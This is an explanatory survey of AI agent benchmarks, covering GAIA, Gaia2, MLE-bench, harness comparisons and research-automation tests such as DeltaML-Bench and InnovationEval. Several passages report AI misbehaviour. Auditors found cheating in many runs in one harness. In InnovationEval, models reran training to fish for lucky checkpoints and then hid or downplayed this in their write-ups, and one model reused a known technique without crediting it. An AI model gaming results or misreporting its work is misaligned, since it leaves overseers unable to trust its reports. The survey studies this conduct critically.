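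GAIA's final set has 466 questions in three levels. The 146 questions at Level 1 generally need no more than one tool and five steps. The 245 at Level 2 need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, while the 75 at Level 3 can need any number of steps and tools. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions so that developers could test their agents. They released the other 300 questions without answers, so developers have to submit their agents' answers to a leaderboard to get a score on them.

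The grader checks only whether the final answer matches the key almost exactly, so agents are instructed to avoid units, abbreviations and commas in numbers unless the question asks for them. An agent gets full credit for a correct guess but none for ten steps of work with a mistake in the last one.

### A GAIA question, step by step

One Level 1 question is about a clinical trial on acne patients and the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, which ran from January to May 2018. The agent has to give the trial's actual enrollment, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator who wrote the question recorded these steps:

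1. Search the web for "nih".
2. Open the NIH website.
3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
4. Limit the results to clinical trials.
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that its dates are January to May 2018.
7. Switch to the table view.
8. Scroll down to the actual enrollment and note the number, which is 90.

This took eight minutes and required only a web browser. No step is difficult, but an agent has to find the right page, confirm that it is the right trial and read the right field. It can take another route, since the grader checks only the final answer, 90. This Level 1 question has eight recorded steps, more than the level's usual limit of five, so the levels are only a rough guide.

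A Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller one, find out which group of astronauts he belonged to, and determine which member of that group spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew. The correct answer, "White; 5876", gives that member's surname and his minutes in space. An agent that misidentifies the man in the photograph can get the answer wrong even if it does every other step correctly.

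### From 15% to 93% on GAIA

The first results fulfilled the designers' aim. GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) got about 15%, compared with the human score of 92%. This table shows those results by level, along with the leading entry on the official leaderboard in June 2026:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, an early agent built on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
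| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People using only the first page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Leading entry, June 2026 | 97.9% | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Even the 15% overstates what GPT-4 could do on its own, because the researchers chose suitable plugins for each question by hand. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools and did much worse.

Mialon and colleagues calculated the human score from the annotators who checked the questions, and counted only valid questions. A question was valid only if at least one of its two checkers reached the expected answer, so the human score could not have fallen below 50%. The annotators were mostly university graduates, so people chosen at random would probably score somewhat lower.

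Scores then rose quickly. In October 2024, *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported that a system called Omne ranked first on the withheld questions, with a score of 40.53%. Omne combined GPT-4o and o1-preview with a search engine, a web browser and a file reader. The leading entry on the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated June 3, 2026, scored 93.36%.

That entry, from CustomGPT.ai Research Lab, also combines several models. It lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a mathematics model called Qwen2.5-Math-72B, and Nemotron-ToolOrchestrator-8B, a small model designed to decide which tool or larger model should handle each part of a task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both date from August 2025, so much of the score comes from how the developers combined the models. The entry is labelled "v22", which suggests that they refined the system over many versions.

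The system scores 1.4 percentage points above the human reference, or about four questions out of 300. It misses only about 20 questions, so GAIA is close to saturation. Some of those questions may be faulty, as Mialon and colleagues warned that a few ambiguities probably remained and that the web pages behind some answers could disappear. The leaderboard no longer accepts scores on the public questions, whose answers anyone can look up, because its maintainers found them "no longer informative".

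Scores are much lower in a Princeton group's own tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes 23 evaluations on 165 public questions, using 14 models and two harnesses. The group's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, gives a best score of 64.85%, for Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose harness. This is almost 30 points below the leading entry on the official leaderboard, but both figures could be right. The Princeton group ran models from 2025 in standard harnesses on the public questions, while the leading entry is a newer system that its developers built up over time.

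As on MLE-bench, the better harness depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at its high reasoning setting, scored 64.2% in the group's own harness and 35.8% in Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. Claude Opus 4, at its standard setting, did better in the Hugging Face harness, scoring 57.6% against 30.3%. The cost of a run varied even more, from about $5 to nearly $1,700.

### What Gaia2 changed

In GAIA, the agent only has to read. It never sends a message or makes a booking, and it can take as long as it likes because nothing important happens while it works. Meta first presented Gaia2 in *ARE* (2025), a paper about the software it runs on, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark in full. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, calendar, shopping and taxis. Each simulated user has a history of messages, contacts and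 appointments totaling 400,000 to 800,000 tokens.

The main change is that the phone's clock keeps running while the model thinks. Emails arrive, friends reply and deadlines pass whether or not the agent is ready. There are 800 scenarios written by people, each focusing on one of five abilities:

- **Execution** tests long series of actions, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
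- **Search** tests finding information across the apps, such as the city where most of the user's friends live.
- **Ambiguity** tests whether the agent asks for clarification when a request is unclear, contradictory or impossible.
- **Adaptability** tests whether it changes course when something happens, such as a friend suggesting another time for a property viewing.
- **Time** tests whether it acts at the right moment.

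Another 320 scenarios reuse 160 of these in two harder versions. In one, tools fail at random and irrelevant messages arrive. In the other, the agent can't use some apps directly and has to send requests to other agents that operate them.

In one Time scenario, the user tells the agent to message each colleague they are meeting that day and ask who is supposed to order the taxi. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent has to order one itself. It must look up the day's meetings, find the colleagues, send the messages, wait and check for replies. A model that spends five minutes thinking after it sends the messages will order the taxi too late, even if its plan is correct.

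### How Gaia2 grades an agent

Froger and colleagues grade the actions that change something, such as sending an email or editing a calendar. The agent can read and search without penalty. For each scenario, annotators listed the changes a correct solution has to make, and the grader checks the agent's changes against that list.

In the taxi scenario, the agent has to message the right people and then order a taxi within a set margin of the right time. Names and other fixed details have to match exactly, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is acceptable. Actions that don't depend on each other can come in any order. The number of actions also has to match, so an agent that orders two taxis fails.

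This is stricter than GAIA's grading, because an agent that takes harmful steps fails even if it reaches the right result. It also depends on the annotators having recorded the right changes, and an unusual but reasonable solution might fail. Froger and colleagues tested the grader against human labels on 450 runs. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. With only a language model as the judge, that second figure fell to 53%, which would have made agents look much better than they were.

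### Gaia2's results

Froger and colleagues ran every model three times per scenario in the same simple harness. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, but it wasn't the best at everything. The overall score is the average of the seven rows above it:

| Ability | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 69.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
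| Search | 79.6% | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| Ambiguity | 51.9% | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Adaptability | 40.4% | 42.1% | 17.5% |
| Time | 0.0% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Noise | 35.4% | 31.2% | 20.4% |
| Other agents | 17.9% | 32.5% | 20.4% |
| Overall | 42.1% | 37.8% | 25.8% |

According to Froger and colleagues, an average human annotator can solve every task, though people took longer than any of the models.

GPT-5 scored zero on the Time tasks mostly because it was slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, its score on those tasks rose to 34.4%, which would have lifted its overall score to about 47%. Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to low to high increased its score on ordinary Execution tasks from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but lowered its score on the urgent Time tasks from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero.

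Counting the delay makes sense because a slow agent is little use to someone who needs a taxi in three minutes. But the Time score then partly measures the speed of a company's servers, and the same model could score higher on faster hardware. Some Time tasks also require several actions at almost the same moment, which is difficult in a harness that allows only one action per step.

In a smaller experiment on the scenarios with other agents, a team of only Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, solved 8.5% of the tasks, and a team of only Claude 4 Sonnet solved 29.3%. The two mixed teams, with one model in charge and the other operating the apps, solved 16.2% and 18.3%. So a stronger model helped in either role, but it didn't fully make up for a weaker partner.

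In June 2026, GPT-5 was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, and the best open model was DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus with 23.1%. Meta had submitted every entry in September 2025. The leading models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do on Gaia2.

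## How do the two kinds of task differ in the work they ask for?

In an ML engineering task, an agent has to keep improving a product whose quality it can measure, while in a general-purpose task it usually has to get one thing right. Two examples that show the difference are the MLE-bench competition about magnetic interactions in molecules, whose description Chan and colleagues reproduce in full, and the GAIA question about how many people enrolled in the *H. pylori* trial.

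### A competition and a question side by side

In the molecule competition, the agent has to predict the scalar coupling constant, the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms. Chemists can calculate it from quantum mechanics, but this takes days or weeks per molecule, so the hosts wanted a fast approximation. Kaggle's training table had 4.66 million pairs of atoms, and each row lists the molecule, the two atoms, the type of coupling and the constant. Other files give the position of every atom. MLE-bench holds back some of the pairs as a test set.

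A sensible agent would work roughly like this:

1. Read the description and match each pair of atoms to their positions.
2. Turn the positions into useful inputs, such as the distance between the atoms.
3. Set some molecules aside for validation.
4. Choose a method, then write and run training code that fits in the machine's memory and the time left.
5. Compare the validation score with earlier ones, change something and train again.
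6. Predict the constant for every test pair, save the file in the required place and check its format.

An agent can easily go wrong at two of these steps. The hosts put each molecule entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so the agent should also set aside whole molecules for validation. If it splits the pairs at random, the same molecules will appear in both its training and validation data, and its validation scores will be too high. The hosts also provide extra files, such as the electric charges on the atoms, but only for the training molecules, so a model that needs those charges as inputs can't make predictions for the test set. Another of these files splits each constant into four components, and an agent could use it by training a model to predict the components and then adding up the predictions.

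The competition's metric is the logarithm of the average error, calculated for each type of coupling and then averaged over the T types:

score = (1/T) × sum over types of ln(mean absolute error for that type)

Lower scores are better, and perfect predictions would score about −20.7 because the hosts set a minimum error of 10⁻⁹. Halving the error on every type lowers the score by 0.69. A 1% cut in error lowers the score by the same amount on any type, so the agent gains most by working on the types where it can cut the error by the largest percentage.

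The GAIA question is a single sentence with no attached files, and the annotator who wrote it took eight minutes to find the answer, 90.

Even at Level 3, the people who checked GAIA's questions took an average of only 17.7 minutes per question. The molecule competition, which is of medium complexity, would take an experienced engineer two to ten hours plus training time, and the agent has 24 hours.

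The competition also gives the agent much better feedback, which makes it easier in that respect. The agent can estimate its score on millions of labeled examples as often as it likes and keep whatever works. In GAIA, the agent has no examples with known answers. It can check that the trial ran from January to May 2018, but it can't measure how close it is to being right.

Better predictions can move an agent up the Kaggle leaderboard, although the medal rate counts only whether it wins a medal. GAIA gives no partial credit, so if the correct answer is 90, answers of 91 and 9,000 both score zero.

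Chance affects both tasks. In the competition, the same code can win a medal on one run and narrowly miss one on the next. GAIA scores only the final answer, which Mialon and colleagues argue makes it robust to randomness in a model's output. Differences in wording don't affect the score, but a model can still reach a different answer on another attempt. They report that GPT-4 without tools scored 9.1% on Level 1, plus or minus 2.5 points, over three runs.

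The two tasks also compare agents with people in different ways. The competition compares the agent with teams from 2019, which used that year's methods, and an agent can beat all of them. On the GAIA question, an agent can at best match the people who found the right answer, so it can outdo people only by getting more questions right overall.

### The abilities each benchmark tests

In the table below, an ability is "tested" if a large share of the tasks depends on it. It is "partly tested" if only some tasks need it, or if the tasks need only a limited form of it.

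| Ability | MLE-bench | AgentBench | GAIA | Gaia2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Experiment design | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Debugging | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Budgeting compute and time | Tested | Partly tested | Absent | Partly tested |
| Web search | Absent | Partly tested | Tested | Absent |
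| Multimodal reading | Partly tested | Absent | Tested | Absent |
| Tool choice | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested | Tested |
| Dealing with people | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly tested |
| Adapting to change | Absent | Partly tested | Absent | Tested |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Many MLE-bench competitions involve images or sound, but a separate model makes the predictions, so an agent can win a medal for classifying photographs without viewing any itself. AgentBench limits the number of turns, which is a simple kind of budget. Gaia2 penalizes slow thinking but not heavy computation. Its agents also message people and ask the user for clarification, but the people are simulated.

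Only MLE-bench tests experiment design. AgentBench's lateral-thinking puzzles come closest, since the model has to choose questions that narrow down the possible explanations. But it never has to build anything and measure the result. No benchmark in the table tests all nine abilities, and MLE-bench and Gaia2 don't fully test any of the same ones.

The table describes what the tasks were designed to require, but an agent may succeed in another way. Mialon and colleagues based GAIA's list of abilities on the tools their annotators used. GPT-4 answered some of the web-browsing questions without a browser, mostly because it had memorized facts that the annotators looked up.

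An agent can also score low in one category because it is weak at something another category tests. Froger and colleagues describe Gaia2's categories as dominant "flavors", because a Time task often requires searching and acting as well. An agent that messages the wrong colleagues fails the taxi scenario even if its timing is perfect. The researchers tried making scenarios that combined three or more abilities, but these were unnatural and didn't give a clear signal.

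### Do ML engineering scores already include general agency?

To win a medal on MLE-bench, an agent has to follow instructions, plan a long job, use tools and recover from errors. These are general skills, so one could argue that an agent that scores well should also be good at many other things, and that a separate test of general agency is unnecessary.

The training experiments in *MLExpert* give this argument some support. A small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, initially won medals on 37.9% of the MLE-bench Lite tasks. Training on general coding and tool-use examples raised this to 47.0%, training on ML engineering and scientific examples raised it to 62.1%, and practice with feedback from the model's own experiments raised it to 72.7%. General training therefore seems to account for about 9 of the 35 points gained. But the 37.9% figure has a standard error of 5.5 points, and the general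 examples included a lot of coding, so the contribution of general agency alone is uncertain.

The finished model, also called MLExpert, also improved at some other tasks. On ten problems from published scientific papers, it beat the published result by more than 10% on five, while the original model did so on none. It also got better at improving algorithms and at designing a harness for another model. All of these tasks involve raising a measurable score through repeated experiments. None requires the agent to browse the web for an obscure fact or reschedule a meeting, so the results don't show whether the skill extends to tasks like those.

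Some older evidence suggests that technical skill helps with some general tasks but not others. Liu and colleagues compared the Llama 2 models with CodeLlama, a version trained further on code. At 13 billion parameters, CodeLlama scored 43.8 on AgentBench's web shopping task and Llama 2 scored 25.3, but on the card game CodeLlama scored 0.0 and Llama 2 scored 26.4. The 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on code helps with tasks that follow a fixed procedure but may weaken more general thinking. The result is suggestive at best, because these are weak models from 2023 and the test set had only 20 card games.

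There is a further problem with the argument. The harness may supply some of the agency that a high score seems to show.

### GPT-4o in three harnesses

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in AIDE, the harness built for Kaggle-style problems; OpenHands, a platform for software-development agents; and MLAB, the research agent from MLAgentBench. They class OpenHands and MLAB as general-purpose because both let the model choose freely among tools, although MLAB was originally used for machine-learning experiments.

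| Harness | Valid submission | Any medal | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% | 16% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8% |
| MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% | 2% |

The three harnesses produced valid files at fairly similar rates, so most of the difference was in the quality of the predictions. Chan and colleagues point to early stopping in OpenHands and MLAB, although they had rewritten the description of MLAB's "Final Answer" tool to discourage it. AIDE instead kept prompting GPT-4o to improve its solution until it reached the limit on time or candidates.

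This explanation is plausible, but Chan and colleagues didn't test it, for example by forcing OpenHands to continue for the full day. AIDE also organizes the search for better solutions and chooses which one to submit, and either could have helped. Its advantage varied by subject. On competitions with tabular data, GPT-4o won medals on 18.8% of attempts in AIDE and 20.0% in OpenHands. On signal processing, it won medals on 29.9% of attempts in AIDE and none in the other two.

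If early stopping was a major cause, GPT-4o's score suffered in the general-purpose harnesses because the model didn't persist enough. In AIDE, the program kept the work going, so a good score there is weak evidence that the model would keep working on a long task by itself.

### General harnesses in 2026

By October 2026, the gap had become much smaller. *MLExpert* compares the project's own harness with two general coding harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on MLE-bench Lite. The project's harness has special tools for running experiments, returning to earlier solutions and discarding results that look unreliable. Unlike AIDE, it lets the model decide what to try next.

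| Model | Medal rate in the MLExpert harness | Medal rate in a general harness | Difference for the general harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) | +7.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) | +4.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) | 0 |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) | −4.5 |
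| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) | −4.5 |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) | −10.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) | −13.6 |

The general harness scored higher than the specialized one for three models, the same for one and lower for five. On average, the specialized harness was only about 2 points better, whereas AIDE had roughly doubled GPT-4o's medal rate compared with OpenHands. Today's models may need less help to keep working, but general coding harnesses have also improved, and we can't separate the two causes from this comparison.

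Most of the individual differences are too small to interpret. Each of the 22 competitions is worth 4.5 points in a single run. GLM-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had only one run in each harness, and their scores differ by just that amount. Two of the general-harness results, for Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, come from another paper. The small models had three runs in each harness, but even Nex-N2.5-mini's 10.6-point difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. The table is evidence that specialized harnesses no longer have a large, consistent advantage, but it is weaker evidence about which harness suits a given model.

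### Is the model or the harness to blame?

Researchers can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Fail* with four models and four general-purpose harnesses. They used six benchmarks, none about ML engineering, and ran each task four times.

The choice of harness could reverse a ranking. On a set of 45 SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36.1% in the Codex harness and MiniMax M3 solved 30.6%. In OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 32.2% and MiniMax solved 62.8%. Switching from Codex to OpenCode lowered DeepSeek's score by about 4 points and raised MiniMax's by about 32, so the effect of the harness depended on the model.

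Zhang and colleagues also record whether each run finished properly, regardless of whether the result was right. Their valid completion rate is the share of attempts that end normally and leave something the grader can use. This makes it possible to sort unsuccessful runs into three groups, each of which suggests a different place to look for the cause:

- If a run ended abnormally, the likely causes include a timeout, a badly formed command or poor recovery from an error.
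- If it ended normally but left nothing the grader could use, the problem was probably in how the agent stopped or submitted its work.
- If it finished properly with a wrong or incomplete result, the agent may have planned badly or failed to carry out its plan.

A similar breakdown is possible for MLE-bench, because Chan and colleagues report how often agents submitted any file at all. These are the results for two models in AIDE:

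| Outcome | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| No submission | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Invalid submission | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| Valid submission, no medal | 46.2% | 65.9% |
| Medal | 8.7% | 16.9% |

The two models submitted invalid files about equally often. GPT-4o more often submitted nothing, which explains almost all of o1-preview's higher rate of valid submissions. Since both models used the same harness, the difference must come from the models, though it might be smaller in a harness that made sure every run saved a file.

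An agent can finish a run properly and still do poor work. Zhang and colleagues tested the model Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a test of multi-day workflows, in several harnesses. In Codex, every run finished properly, but the average score was only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, 88% of runs finished properly and the average was 70.4. In DeepAgents, only 53% finished properly, but the average was 58.7. Nearly a third of that score came from runs that had done some of the work but didn't finish properly.

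Zhang and colleagues looked for one fault that might explain the low scores. In some runs, the model's reasoning described a next step, but its response contained neither an action nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in a fourth harness, Pi, where the average score was 11.9, and in 6.8% of runs in Codex. It never happened in OpenCode or DeepAgents. The model and the harness both contributed to these failures, because the model produced an empty response and the harness didn't get it to try again. But within Pi and Codex, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so this fault can't be the main reason for the low scores, and much of the gap remained unexplained even with a detailed record of every run.

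Some qualities do seem to belong mainly to one side. DeepSeek's valid completion rate, averaged over four benchmarks, stayed between 91% and 94% in all four harnesses. OpenCode was the best harness overall, and it stayed first when Zhang and colleagues left out any one model or benchmark. To measure what is left over, they calculate a residual for each pairing:

residual = pair's rate − model's average rate − harness's average rate + overall average rate

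The gap between the actual valid completion rate and the rate predicted from the averages would be zero if the model and the harness affected the rate independently. Kimi K2.7 in Pi was 8.7 points above its predicted rate, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the same harness was 5.3 points below.

Froger and colleagues ran every model on Gaia2 in one simple harness, which makes the comparison between models fairer. They also tried a version of the harness that could call several tools at once. It saved time and tokens but didn't improve performance, so they concluded that the limits they observed were in the models. Two such similar harnesses are limited evidence for that conclusion, given how much MiniMax gained on SWE-bench from a change of harness.

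A benchmark score therefore measures a model in a particular harness, with a particular amount of time and hardware. To attribute an advantage to the model, researchers need to show that it holds in several harnesses, and to attribute it to the harness, they need to test that harness with several models. This would take a lot of compute for ML engineering. Running each of four models four times in each of four harnesses on the full MLE-bench would take up to 115,200 GPU hours.

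## What do ML engineering benchmarks leave out?

The main gap in MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that its Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a metric to optimize. Real AI research often starts without a clear problem statement, and finding the right data and metric is part of the work. An agent that wins a medal has shown it can do the middle of a project, after someone else has decided what to work on and before anyone uses the result.

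MLE-bench also doesn't test whether agents can work in a large existing codebase, train language models at the scale of an AI company, or invent new methods. Researchers have since built tests for all three, and agents do much better on some than on others.

### Choosing the problem and the metric

FrontierML, a benchmark from the startup Synthetic Sciences, leaves the choice of metric to the agent. Each of its 25 tasks is an open problem in machine learning, such as pretraining a language model without backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. The agent has 12 hours, access to H100 GPUs, and collections of papers and datasets. It can't see the criteria for the final grade, so it has to devise its own measure of progress and decide how much to trust that measure.

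According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a news report from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average normalized score of five models, at 0.523. No model reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. The average doesn't show whether the agents chose poor metrics or chose good ones but failed to improve on them. Synthetic Sciences is releasing 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, so outsiders can investigate this, although future models may see those problems in training.

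*IdeaTaste* (2026) deals with the earlier decision of what to study. Agents search a collection of papers and write research proposals, which are compared with the 2026 papers that cite work in the same collection. The benchmark measures how well the proposals match those papers and how varied the proposals are. The same measurements among the 2026 papers themselves serve as the human baseline. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, the agents fell well short of that baseline. They were better at finding the directions that researchers went on to pursue than at turning those directions into the concrete approaches that researchers used.

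This test measures agreement with other researchers, which isn't the same as good judgment. An agent that proposes an excellent idea nobody pursued gets no credit. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both tests found that agents lack some of the abilities needed to choose a project, but they found different weaknesses.

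### Working in other people's code

In MLE-bench, the agent writes a program from scratch. Researchers more often start with someone else's code, and *DeltaML-Bench* tests agents in that situation. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent gets a research paper, the paper's code and dataset, and the published result it has to beat. The tasks include predicting the properties of molecules, detecting defects in industrial products and summarizing news articles.

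The code is real, but the selection process favored repositories that were easier to run. The developers started with about 380 candidates and had workers try to set up each one in 15 to 20 minutes. They dropped any whose data they couldn't get, and any whose training wouldn't start or would take more than 24 hours. An agent that can handle the remaining 48 might still struggle with a typical research repository.

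The results depended heavily on the harness. With six hours per run, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of runs in a standard harness and 33.9% in ARG, a harness that explores a tree of possible solutions. With 12 hours per run in ARG, GPT-5 reached 49.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 19.8%. Part of the gap between the harnesses may come from cheating, which the auditors found in up to 47.9% of runs in the standard harness and in none of those in ARG. Both models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

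DeltaML-Bench also has a graded score, the percentage by which the agent improves on the published result. These percentages are hard to compare across tasks because the maximum possible improvement depends on the metric. In a wireless-sensing task with a published accuracy of 93.94%, even a perfect model would improve by only 6.5% (6.06/93.94). When the metric is an error, the improvement can be as high as 100%. GPT-5's average improvement of about 10% in ARG therefore depends a lot on which metrics the tasks use.

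*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also starts from existing research code, but it removes most of the practical difficulty. Each agent gets a working baseline and a list of the files it may edit. All agents use the same code editor and model, GPT-5.4, so they differ only in how they decide what to try next. The 18 tasks cover basic problems in machine learning, such as making predictions fairer or learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Zou and colleagues criticize Kaggle-style tests for giving little attention to problems like these.

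The score puts different metrics on a common scale:

score = max(0, (agent's result − baseline result) / |best possible result − worst possible result|)

An agent that raises accuracy from 60% to 79% scores 0.19. The best agent, a version of The AI Scientist that runs an elaborate tree search, averaged 0.193 over three rounds of 100 experiments per task. Autoresearch, a simpler agent that keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, averaged 0.192. It did well on tasks where small changes often help and got stuck on tasks where they rarely do.

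The two versions of the paper report different findings about what makes an agent good at research. The February version had eight tasks and found that agents with more diverse solutions did better. In the larger May version, an agent's final score was significantly associated with early progress and a consistent direction, but not with the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried. The versions measure diversity somewhat differently, but the change in results is a reason not to rely much on either finding yet.

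### Training language models at scale

A single validation run in FML-bench takes at most 40 minutes on one GPU, so an agent can try a hundred ideas. Training a large language model takes much more compute, and most tests include only a small version of it.

RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems with time limits, was an early step in this direction. PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do. It gives an agent 10 hours on one H100 to improve a small language model's performance on a given test. The agent builds the whole training process itself, including the choice of data. According to the newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*), early results show that agents can do this, "but not as well as humans."

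The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preview, gives an idea of how much compute larger tests would need. It lists a sample pretraining task that takes 18,432 H100 hours per run and a post-training task that takes 20,864. The pretraining task uses over 1,800 times as much GPU time as a PostTrainBench run, and about ten times as much as a pass through all 75 MLE-bench competitions, which run on a much weaker GPU.

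A researcher can't keep repeating a run of 18,432 GPU hours until something works, so they have to predict from small experiments whether an idea will still help in a large one. *MLS-Bench*, presented at a 2026 conference, tests part of this skill. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent improves one component of a machine-learning system and has to show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. An agent could win a Kaggle medal without showing this, by using a trick that works on only one dataset.

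### Inventing a method

PaperBench, a benchmark from 2025, has agents replicate published AI research, so it doesn't test whether they can come up with research ideas of their own. InnovationEval tests whether an agent can discover a technique as good as one that human researchers recently published and that the agent has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents its first results for Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI.

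The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU hours each and told them to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The models had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, implement them and analyze the results until they succeeded or gave up.

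Neither model's technique came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique would have raised it from 50 to 51.5. Even that gain seems to have come from methods GPT-5.6 Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

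Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation, which can raise the best score even if the method is useless. If the scores of identical runs follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

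By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models were available that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never named the technique in its own write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and dropped it after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble implementing an idea known to work as well as coming up with ideas.

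The 15% is limited evidence because it comes from a comparison with a single paper, which describes a success. Other human researchers with 3,000 GPU hours would often have found nothing worth publishing, so a typical researcher would achieve less in one attempt than the human reference. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, but that wouldn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result.

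### An open question, graded by experts

InnovationEval still gives agents a metric to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without one, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers and had one of each paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a top conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

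One question was whether it is possible to break a chatbot's personality down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when the model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data has changed harmlessly, and it has to work without access to the right answers.

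The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had six days per paper, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the web. These were the grades:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
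| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Both overall grades are clear rejections, but the engineering went well. The agent ran hundreds of experiments, repaired its GPU set-up when it broke, and compiled finished papers. The only technical problem it couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

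The agent had trouble deciding what its experiments meant and what to do next. For the personality paper, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. For the alarm paper, it considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could use the model's inner workings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail.

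The agent could send drafts to a copy of itself that acted as a reviewer. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the same criticisms as the human graders. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but never started again with a new approach. It finished both papers with more than half its model budget unspent, and both were over the page limit.

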